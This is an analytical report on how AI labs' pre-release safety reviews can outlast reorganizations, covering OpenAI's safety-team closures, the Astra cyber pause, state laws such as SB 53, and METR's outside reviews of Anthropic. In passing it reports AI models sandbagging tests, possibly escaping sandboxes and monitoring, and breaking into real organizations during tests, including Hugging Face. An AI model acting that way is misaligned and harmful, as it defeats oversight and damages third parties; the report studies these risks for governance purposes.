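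A safety team at Anthropic depends mostly on the founders. This protects it from impatient shareholders. Amodei paused general releases only eleven days after the shares began trading, and a chief executive who feared his shareholders would probably have waited longer. But the protection will last only as long as the founders stay and keep their present views. Their special share lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds it (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

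### Whether Anthropic can afford to wait

Anthropic updated its filing on 2 November with results for the third quarter of 2026. Revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of it was an accounting charge caused by the rising value of the company's convertible notes, so it is a poor guide to whether Anthropic can pay its testers.

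Anthropic's spending commitments matter more, and they are the best evidence for the objection's second step. Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so the total is about thirteen years of revenue and the amount due in the first year is slightly more than a year's revenue. Anthropic can keep these promises only if it continues to grow quickly or raises more money, and both depend on models that don't exist yet.

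Revenue on this scale also creates slack, meaning resources beyond what a company needs to keep going. If the eight cost $1 million each a year, Anthropic takes in the full $8 million in about an hour. A delay is more expensive. If a new model would raise revenue by 10%, launching it six weeks late would cost almost $800 million, which is more than the quarter's operating loss. But that is only about half of one per cent of the $146.6 billion Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, before it sold any shares to the public. Executives would notice the loss, but they couldn't honestly call it unaffordable.

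Computing power seems to be Anthropic's scarcest resource. The company mainly blamed its operating loss on expensive computing bought under short-term contracts. An extra week of tests on a large model may therefore compete with paying customers for chips, and Superalignment seems to have lost that kind of competition. A growing lab can probably hire another tester more easily than it can give its existing testers the chips they need.

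Customers may pay for some of the safety work. A bank that lets an AI agent move money has good reason to choose a lab that can prove its agents stay within their limits. A safety team whose results win such contracts could expect more influence, like the departments at Illinois that brought in grants. As with the product-quality argument, this gives labs little reason to fund tests on biological weapons. Customers also care about price. Nolan reports that new model prices and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

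Anthropic's public purpose doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that some might value the stock less because of it. In November, the shares sold above the expected price range, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). Nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the public purpose, but any discount was too small to keep the company from raising a record sum.

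### Google DeepMind and its parent

Google DeepMind doesn't have to persuade outside investors to fund it, because it is a division of Alphabet, which made a profit of more than $100 billion in 2025, much of it from advertising. It doesn't depend on revenue from any single model to pay for its chips. If financial need were the main reason for rushed reviews, DeepMind should be visibly more patient than OpenAI or Anthropic.

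The evidence from 2025 doesn't fit that prediction. Google's overdue model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in the same month as the report of OpenAI's shortened tests. A late document doesn't prove that testing was rushed, and two labs are a tiny sample. But a rich parent company can have its own reasons to hurry. Alphabet earns much of its money from search, and people who ask a chatbot instead may stop using a search engine.

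DeepMind also has only one source of money. Its leaders tried for years to negotiate more legal independence from Google, but the talks failed in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. DeepMind has no equivalent of the OpenAI Foundation or Anthropic's trust to appoint directors who could protect a safety team. If Alphabet's executives cut the team's budget, DeepMind couldn't find another investor to replace the money.

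For the eight, an independent committee that can make a product team wait is probably worth more than a rich parent.

### What the eight can keep

The lab controls the team's jobs, computing power and formal authority, and the eight members can use them only while someone above them agrees. The members have their own expertise and reputations, and they decide whether to stay or leave. Some also have money from selling shares, which they could use to support safety work elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, recorded $2 billion in charges in the third quarter for a programme that matches employees' donations.

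Unfortunately, the resources the eight can keep will leave when they do. The sign-off will still need testers, chips and authority after that, and only the lab can supply those. So the eight should use their own resources to secure the lab's while they are still hard to replace. If the lab needs them for an important launch, they can make their help conditional on reserved computing power, direct access to the board for the officer, and permanent posts for their successors. They should get these commitments in writing before they train their successors.

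Published tests are an exception, since they are outside the lab's control and remain available after the eight leave. If the eight publish their methods, a successor can learn them, a competitor can copy them, and an outside evaluator can run them on any model it can access. The most dangerous tests would have to stay private, because a detailed test for biological weapons could also help someone make them.

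## A dedicated team or responsibility spread across the lab

Permanent posts would give the lab a safety team after the eight have left, but the sign-off may not need one. Some people think a safety practice has succeeded when engineers and product managers do the work as part of their ordinary jobs, so its team can dissolve. Others think a duty shared by everyone doesn't get done.

Suppose the lab closes the team and tells each of its ten product groups to test its own models. The groups will probably keep running the automated tests, because those are on the launch checklist. But the hacking tasks will need replacing as models improve, and each group can reasonably wait for another to write new ones.

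### Making someone responsible

The best general evidence for making a specific person or team responsible for a goal comes from companies' efforts to get more women and black people into management. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 private American workplaces. They used the workforce reports that employers filed with the federal government between 1971 and 2002, and surveyed the employers about when each programme began.

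Employers made the broadest gains in diversity among managers when they made particular people responsible for it, by writing a plan with goals, hiring diversity staff or appointing a committee. After a workplace appointed a committee, the odds of finding a white woman in a management job rose by about 19%, compared with about 27% for black women and 12% for black men. Other employers set up mentoring and networks, trained managers to recognize bias, or graded them on diversity. Training and grading did the least, but they worked better at workplaces that had also made someone responsible.

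Kalev and her colleagues compared each workplace with itself over time, so lasting differences between employers can't explain the result. But a new chief executive who cared about diversity could explain it, if she both appointed the committee and promoted more women. The study also measured an outcome that is easy to count, unlike the catastrophes a safety team prevents.

The study is a good argument against relying on training to make everyone at a lab care about safety. It supports a separate team less strongly, because diversity committee members usually came from several departments and had other jobs. A lab could get the same benefit by making named people in each product group responsible for testing and having someone check that they do it.

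### Losing standing through success

For a 2017 article in the *Journal of Management Studies*, David Risi and Christopher Wickert interviewed corporate social responsibility managers whose practices had spread into ordinary work at multinational companies. They found that as social responsibility became routine and departments such as purchasing took over the work, the specialists could become less central to the company. Earlier researchers had generally expected a practice and the occupation devoted to it to gain importance together. Some of the managers saw making themselves unnecessary as part of their job.

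So the eight shouldn't conclude that their review is failing just because executives have stopped inviting them to meetings. But a team also loses standing when executives stop caring about its work, and an executive who wants a weaker review can call closing the team a sign of success. Interviews with the specialists don't help much to distinguish these cases, because a manager who has handed over a task may not know how well the purchasing department now does it.

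When a lab closes its safety team, the only way to tell whether others have taken over its work is to trace each task. Someone should be able to name the person who now runs each test and the person who will replace the test when it becomes too easy.

### The closures at OpenAI

OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff more often, and more publicly, than any other frontier lab.

| Team | Its job | What happened | Where the work went |
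|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI much more capable than people | Closed in May 2024, after ten months | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for such AI | Closed in October 2024 | Other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | Closed in February 2026, after about 17 months | Other teams |
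| Safety teams generally | Alignment, safeguards and testing | Merged with research in July 2026 | One vice-president for both |
| Preparedness | Testing for catastrophic risks | Closed in late July 2026, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | Senior staff, divided by subject |

OpenAI usually explained these changes as a way of spreading the work. After Superalignment's leaders resigned, with the computing power promised to the team still in dispute, the company said it would integrate the group more deeply across its research. It called the end of Mission Alignment a routine reorganization. But Miles Brundage, who had led the AGI Readiness work, wrote as he left that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for artificial general intelligence.

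These closures show that a safety team at OpenAI can't be expected to last long, though critics often go further and cite them together as evidence that the company is abandoning safety. The first three teams didn't run release reviews, so their closure is weak evidence about whether a review can outlast its team.

OpenAI's merger of safety into research in July 2026 is more relevant. Citing a report in Wired, Stan (2026) writes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that safety teams began reporting to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024 and whose work had included the evaluations for dangerous capabilities, was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Stan adds that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under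 a research leader.

A merger of this kind lets testers object to researchers' choices while they are still easy to change, since researchers make most of the important choices about a model long before its release. The disadvantage is that one person now has to weigh a bad test result against her own training schedule. She can also settle disagreements between testers and researchers without the chief executive or the board hearing about them.

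### Two accounts of the Preparedness team

According to the Financial Times, OpenAI closed the Preparedness team a few weeks later and gave its areas of work, such as biological risk and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that nobody seems to have lost a job and that the company described the change as streamlining before a stock market listing.

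An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company's research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI all reported to Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin acknowledged that she should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing her article.

The two accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. In both, different people are in charge of different risks, and Constantin notes that this is undisputed. They disagree about whether those people still form a team. The disagreement would only be about wording if Jain brought them together every week to compare results, but it would be serious if each of them worked mainly for someone else and sent her a report before a launch. Neither account settles which is closer to the truth.

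The spokesperson's three subjects match the three "tracked" categories in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. The framework also has five research categories for dangers that OpenAI is still learning to measure. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it could. Another is a model's ability to undermine the safeguards around it. The spokesperson named no leader for the research categories, though OpenAI may well have one.

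Such dangers are the hardest to divide by subject. A model that sandbags could mislead both the biology and the hacking testers. OpenAI also warns in the framework that a model that is good at hacking and can work for a long time without direction might get past the sandbox and monitoring. The company could then lose its ability to track the other risks. A cybersecurity leader might see only the hacking part of that problem, so someone has to be responsible for the combination.

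### From a named team to named offices

In the first version of the framework, OpenAI (2023) gave the Preparedness team most of the practical work. The team would run evaluations, forecast risks, update a scorecard, manage safety drills, report to the Safety Advisory Group and maintain the framework itself. OpenAI could not have closed the team without rewriting the framework or openly ignoring it.

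The team still existed in February 2025, when OpenAI's *Paris summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025) described it separately from the advisory group. Two months later, OpenAI published a second version of the framework that didn't mention the team. It assigned oversight to the advisory group and the head of the safety organization, and final decisions to the chief executive or someone the chief executive chose. For most other tasks, OpenAI wrote "we" without naming a team or role.

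This change made the framework more durable in one respect, because a duty that belongs to an office can continue when people and departments change. That continuity is part of Zucker's definition of an institution. The change also removed an obstacle to closing the team, because the company could now split up the testers without changing its policy.

The offices that remain have limited independence. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. Leadership can decide without the group, so the group can't block a launch by delaying its advice. The board can reverse a decision, but someone has to tell the board about it first.

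### Astra and the August pause

About a week after the reported closure, on the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). For a model at that level, the framework required the company to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

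The next day, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the framework. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra and cybersecurity research workloads were still on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first.

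The better-known two-week pause in reinforcement learning is weaker evidence that the framework determined OpenAI's decisions. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) presented the pause alongside the framework's commitment to pause at Critical, and quoted the company saying that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that it had paused the training after the Hugging Face incident to make its systems more secure. It might therefore have paused even if Astra had weak hacking abilities. The company also held back some larger training runs, and restarted a large one on 28 August after the new requirements were in place.

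OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. Some training and evaluation continued because it already met the stricter requirements. The company can argue that a partial halt was enough, since the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified the new standards. A stricter reader could reply that OpenAI was writing those standards while the work continued, and that the people who wanted to continue helped decide what counted as meeting them. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It announced the rewrite eleven days after finding that Astra might have reached that level.

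The framework still bound OpenAI, but loosely. The rating obliged the company to take expensive measures, and leadership decided how far they went. Astra went on general release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). By then OpenAI had judged the safeguards sufficient. In OpenAI's own test, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company had further safeguards in case the model failed to refuse.

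Skilled testing also seems to have continued, at least for hacking. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public between June and August. Replacing a test that is no longer informative is work that a lab might neglect after closing its safety team.

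This is good evidence that the review could survive a reorganization, one of the four tests of whether a practice has stuck, but not that it could survive without its specialists. Most of them were probably still there, doing similar work for a different manager. Hacking was also what OpenAI's leaders worried about most that month, because OpenAI's models had just broken into another company. A better test would be whether OpenAI still writes new biological tests in 2028 if no incident has reminded anyone why they matter.

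### Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft kept a central office but lost the people who helped product teams follow its rules. Its Ethics and Society team had about 30 members in 2020 and about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. Platformer reported in March 2023 that the company had laid off the rest. An executive had told the team about very strong pressure to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

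Microsoft still had its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules and reviews sensitive uses of AI. But a former member of the team told Platformer that colleagues used to read the office's principles and not know how they applied to a product. The team's job had been to work that out. Without that help, a product manager may fill in the form correctly and still miss the problem it was meant to reveal.

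Meta dissolved its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to generative AI products. The company said those employees would continue to support responsible AI work across Meta. A specialist inside a product team learns about problems earlier than one in a separate department, but she also reports to a manager who has to meet a launch date.

Meta continued its wider privacy and safety reviews, which the team had not run. In May 2025, NPR reported that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would complete a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complicated ones. An agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required Meta to review products for privacy, but the company could still change who or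 what did the reviewing.

The two cases suggest that a lab can keep a review's paperwork more easily than the people who understand it. They can't show that closing a team weakened a review's power to stop a launch, because outsiders don't know how often reviewers delayed products before and after the closure.

### Protection like an independent agency's

A lab that keeps a dedicated team could make the team harder to punish. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) proposes copying features of American bodies such as the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates. A president facing an election might want lower rates, but the Federal Reserve's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for cause. The Federal Reserve also funds itself, mainly with interest on the government securities it holds.

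Caputo's Lawfare article uses OpenAI as its main example. He points out that the chief executive controlled who served on the Safety Advisory Group, while the board relied on that group and the Preparedness team for information about risk. If the team found a danger and the group dismissed it, the board might never learn enough to intervene.

He recommends that the board ratify appointments to the group and the team, that members be protected against removal, and that a separate fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth pay for their work. He wants these protections in addition to an independent board or trust, because a committee at the top can't do much if the people below it are afraid to report bad news.

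Protection against removal, the most familiar of the three, would give a tester less reason to soften an unwelcome result for fear of losing her job. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust. If such a rule had covered them, it could have required the company to prove its case to the board first.

A rule protecting testers' jobs wouldn't have prevented the reported closure of the Preparedness team, since nobody appears to have lost a job. An executive can keep every tester employed and still give them different work or a different manager, or deny them access to the next model. The rule protects the review only if it also covers the testers' duties.

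A separate fund has a similar gap, because the team would still depend on the lab for chips and unreleased models. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, can carry out its main task with its own resources. If the eight cost $8 million a year and the fund earned 4% after inflation, $200 million would pay them indefinitely, which a large lab could afford.

Caputo acknowledges that independent teams slow decisions and use money that could go towards useful products. He also notes that American courts had been turning against independent agencies since the Supreme Court's decision in *Seila Law v. CFPB* in 2020. A private company can still write protections into its own rules, but the trend shows that such protections need someone willing to enforce them. In 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, another of Caputo's examples, although the law allowed removal only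 for cause.

In a lab, a protected officer may be wrong or bad at the job, and the people waiting to launch will have trouble replacing her. Fixed terms would limit this risk. Researchers may also stop telling her about problems informally if they see her as an outside inspector. This is harder to solve, and it is a good reason to keep some testers close to the researchers even if the officer who signs off is independent of them.

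Caputo thinks labs would still need outside regulation, and that internal institutions might fail even with his protections. The full proposal is probably too much for a small team to ask for, but requiring board approval for any change to the review's duties is more realistic. An executive who wanted to close, split or move the team would first have to tell the board in writing who would run each test, combine the results and write new tests. She could still reorganize the team, but the board would have a list of names to check a year later.

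## Rules and evaluators outside the lab

A board can lose interest in checking a list of names, but an executive will find it harder to weaken the review if regulators, rivals and the testers' own profession also expect the lab to have one.

### Where outside expectations come from

Such expectations reach a lab through the three pressures that DiMaggio and Powell described. Coercive pressure can come from a law or an informal demand, such as a government buyer asking for test results before signing a contract. Mimetic pressure leads organizations to copy others when nobody knows what works, so a new lab might borrow a rival's published thresholds for biological risk. Normative pressure comes from a shared profession, so a tester who has run release reviews at two labs will think a third lab should have them too.

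The eight would like the practice to be supported by law, imitation among labs, and professional norms, because each can fail separately. A legislature can repeal a law, and labs that adopted the practice by copying a leader may drop it when the leader does. A professional norm is harder to abolish, but it has little influence on a product manager from a different profession.

### How the safety framework spread

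The safety framework has faced all three pressures in about three years. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then part of the Alignment Research Center. METR proposed that a developer state in advance which capabilities its current protections could handle and, if a model exceeded those capabilities, stop until the protections improved. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023, about a week before METR publicly explained the idea.

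Those early steps look mostly normative. A small group of researchers who knew one another, some at labs and some at nonprofits, agreed on what a careful developer should do. They also changed employers. Holden Karnofsky argued for such policies at a think tank in 2024, and a year later he co-authored Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The documents had the same basic structure of dangerous capabilities, thresholds and responses, which suggests imitation. The British government had also asked leading labs to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so part of the pressure was coercive from the start. We can't tell from the dates alone how much each pressure mattered.

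At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. Nobody could enforce these promises, and several companies missed the deadline. Still, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks by December 2025.

Labs can also copy each other in weakening their safety policies. After Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, any rival that wanted to soften its own could cite a respected example.

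### What the laws kept and what they dropped

California's legislature first tried to regulate catastrophic risk in 2024 with SB 1047. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, and required yearly outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. On 29 September 2025 he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

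SB 53 places its strictest requirements on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they review their risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively within the company. They must also publish a report with each new model and send the state summaries of the risks from internal use.

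The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, which included a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended version no longer included the ban.

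Both states enacted the framework without the part that would have given a government the power to forbid a release. Supporters of the milder laws can argue that no American law on catastrophic AI risk would exist if they had insisted on that power.

European law is stricter. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include catastrophic ones. A code of practice published in July 2025 gives them a recognized way to comply. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show that it meets the same obligations another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

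| Rule | What a large developer must do | Who enforces it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Publish a framework and hold back models above its own risk limits | Nobody | The review, but only by promise |
| SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Publish and follow a framework, revisit it yearly, report on new models and serious incidents | California's attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation | Publication, and any review described in the framework |
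| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same, with incident reports within 72 hours | New York's attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million; a new state office monitors developers | As in California |
| EU AI Act and code (enforceable since August 2026) | Assess and reduce risks; under the code, proceed only if they are acceptable, and send the regulator a report | The European Commission's AI Office, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The review itself, though the developer proposes what counts as acceptable |

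The European code also covers two of the eight's main worries. Signatories have to assign responsibility for managing systemic risks, and give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A safety team that keeps losing chips to other projects could quote that commitment to the executive who reassigns the chips, though it would still have to argue about what "enough" means.

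The size of the fines matters too. Anthropic, with revenue of $68 billion a year, takes in California's $1 million fine about every eight minutes, while Europe's 3% fine would be roughly $2 billion. In the earlier example, a six-week delay cost almost $800 million. A lab that cared only about money would rather pay California's fine than accept the delay, but might accept the delay to avoid Europe's. Executives also worry about customers, lawsuits and their own reputations, so even a small fine can matter if it comes with a public finding that the lab broke its word.

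The most useful part of SB 53 for the eight is the duty to follow the published framework. If the lab writes the sign-off into its framework and names the office that signs, skipping the sign-off breaks the law. The law probably doesn't protect a sign-off that exists only in an internal checklist.

The lab can still weaken this protection by changing the framework. After a significant change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. On Monday, an executive could remove the officer's power to refuse, then release the model on Tuesday and explain the change the following month. She would still have to explain it publicly, which most internal rules don't require.

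SB 53 can also drift, because its definition of a frontier model depends on computing power. A lab that learned to train an equally dangerous model with less computing power could fall outside the law. Lawmakers anticipated this and told a state department to recommend updated definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to act on them.

### Symbolic compliance

Companies wrote the first version of these rules, and the sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar pattern in how American employers responded to civil rights law after 1964. The law prohibited discrimination but did not say clearly what employers had to do to avoid it. Employers created equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers recommended as the way to comply. In time, judges began to treat these as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking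 whether they worked. Edelman called this symbolic compliance, and argued that companies had helped decide the meaning of the law that was supposed to govern them.

*When Organizations Rule*, a 2011 article by Edelman and her colleagues, analysed 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. It found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' internal structures, such as complaint procedures. Settled disputes left no opinion to study, so the article can't show how these structures affected most complaints. The Supreme Court made part of this deference explicit in 1998, when it ruled that an employer could sometimes defend itself against a harassment claim by pointing to a complaint procedure the employee had unreasonably failed to use.

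Ari Waldman, whose criticism of privacy reviews came up earlier, applies Edelman's argument to privacy law. For example, a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Facebook to hire an outside assessor every two years. Its assessor, PwC, told the commission in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively over the previous two years. During that time, Facebook had learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of its users.

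The objection to the safety laws follows the same steps. "Catastrophic risk" is a vague idea, the labs had already designed a document for managing it, and legislators then required that document. Regulators who lack the skill to judge a test for biological weapons may check only that a test exists. The lab's paperwork would then make its review look lawful, and the eight would find it harder to argue that the review needs more time.

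Some evidence so far supports this. OpenAI answered the complaint that its system cards omitted risk tiers by pointing to its older framework. If California's attorney general accepts that answer without asking whether anyone assessed the missing risks, the result will resemble what Edelman found in the courts.

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months, in 133 million exchanges between its models and contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company lowered its February verdict as a result. A framework was in force during those months but didn't prevent the failure. The duty to write regular reports may have helped bring it to light, though, because someone had to check what the safeguards were doing.

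Labs also try to influence laws directly, and a lab that sincerely wants regulation can still prefer rules that fit what it already does. In October 2026, a draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it stronger in some ways than an existing proposal and weaker in others. He doubted that it was better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

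There is some evidence against the objection, though it is weaker. Some of the structures that Edelman studied did have effects, such as the diversity committees in Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly's research. A structure that begins as a symbol can therefore be useful if someone is responsible for it. SB 53 is also clearer than early civil rights law on one point, because it prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A court doesn't need to know any biology to compare a lab's published promise with what the lab did.

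The objection is probably right about the review's quality but partly wrong about whether the review continues. California's law makes it risky for a lab to stop doing a review it has described in public. The law does much less to keep the review from becoming shallow, and a lab that fears being caught breaking a promise has a reason to promise less. The eight would then have a lawful review with a vague public description, unless someone outside the lab can judge the work itself.

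### METR's reviews of Anthropic

For its pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the danger that AI agents working inside a company might act against the company's wishes. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, which suggests that outside review had begun to spread among rival labs the way frameworks did.

METR's longest series of reviews is at Anthropic, and it began with a review of a pilot report by Bowman and colleagues. Anthropic released the report in October 2025 with METR's review and an internal one, and described the exercise as practice for obligations its policy might later impose. The eight could also try their review once before anyone has to pass it, to find problems while they are still easy to fix.

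In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR relied mainly on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, but advised readers to consult the original review, which described the version METR first received.

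An internal tester could also have found the miscounted answer, but she would probably have corrected it before publication, and nobody outside the lab would have learned how thin the evidence was. An outside reviewer can leave a record of the first attempt.

On 20 October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own. METR's best guess was that the claim was right as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

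Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but removed nothing. METR described the review as "relatively lightweight" because it rested only on the internal report.

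### More access, with redactions

METR's access had started to improve by then. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. It said evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it for money or operations. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff would have nearly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team, along with company hardware and desks. Anthropic gave up its veto over the publication of their risk analysis.

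Anthropic kept the right to redact confidential information. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers go faster. The agreement allowed METR to disclose the redactions and to list, in general terms, what it couldn't discuss.

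Anthropic's reason is plausible. A detailed account of how a lab speeds up its research would help a rival, and many people who worry about AI risk would not want it published. But under this arrangement, the public has to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's without seeing the evidence behind either.

METR's access revealed a small but telling difference between the public and private versions of one claim, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public Risk Report for August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

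The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but 2 was close to the threshold for action. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, yet found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended share-sale filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, and it may have been about to say so anyway. Still, the review would have made it much easier for a tester inside the company to argue for the higher reading.

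An outside request for records can also lead a lab to find an incident it had missed. After Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during tests, its staff began collecting transcripts to give METR. They found a batch that their first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed. The batch contained a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

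### Two doubts about outside evaluators

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* concludes that METR is not one. The commentator Gyges (2026) points out that, by METR's own account, some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from an audit. He also objects to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, while Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

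He is right about authority, since METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't delay a model's release. His point about social ties is harder to assess, because the same ties probably helped METR get access and understand what it saw. METR's published criticism is also sharper than one would expect from a captured reviewer. But Anthropic chose to let METR's work continue, and we don't know what either side would do if METR concluded that the company should withdraw its best-selling model.

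In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that outside groups could usefully verify safety commitments, but fears that people are talking about "auditing" before the science can support it. A financial auditor has a standard to compare accounts with, whereas labs rarely make claims precise enough to verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. If a lab trains a model on tests similar to those evaluators use, a good score may only show that the model has learned to pass them.

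This is another case of decoupling between means and ends, and adding an outside evaluator doesn't fix it, because the evaluator can run the same uninformative test as the lab. Cotra proposes publishing more of the evidence so that other researchers can debate it and develop better standards. Anthropic's redactions in November, however reasonable, worked against that.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

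METR has also worked with OpenAI, which asked it to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. METR released its report in late August 2026. In early October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's own investigation of the break-in, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

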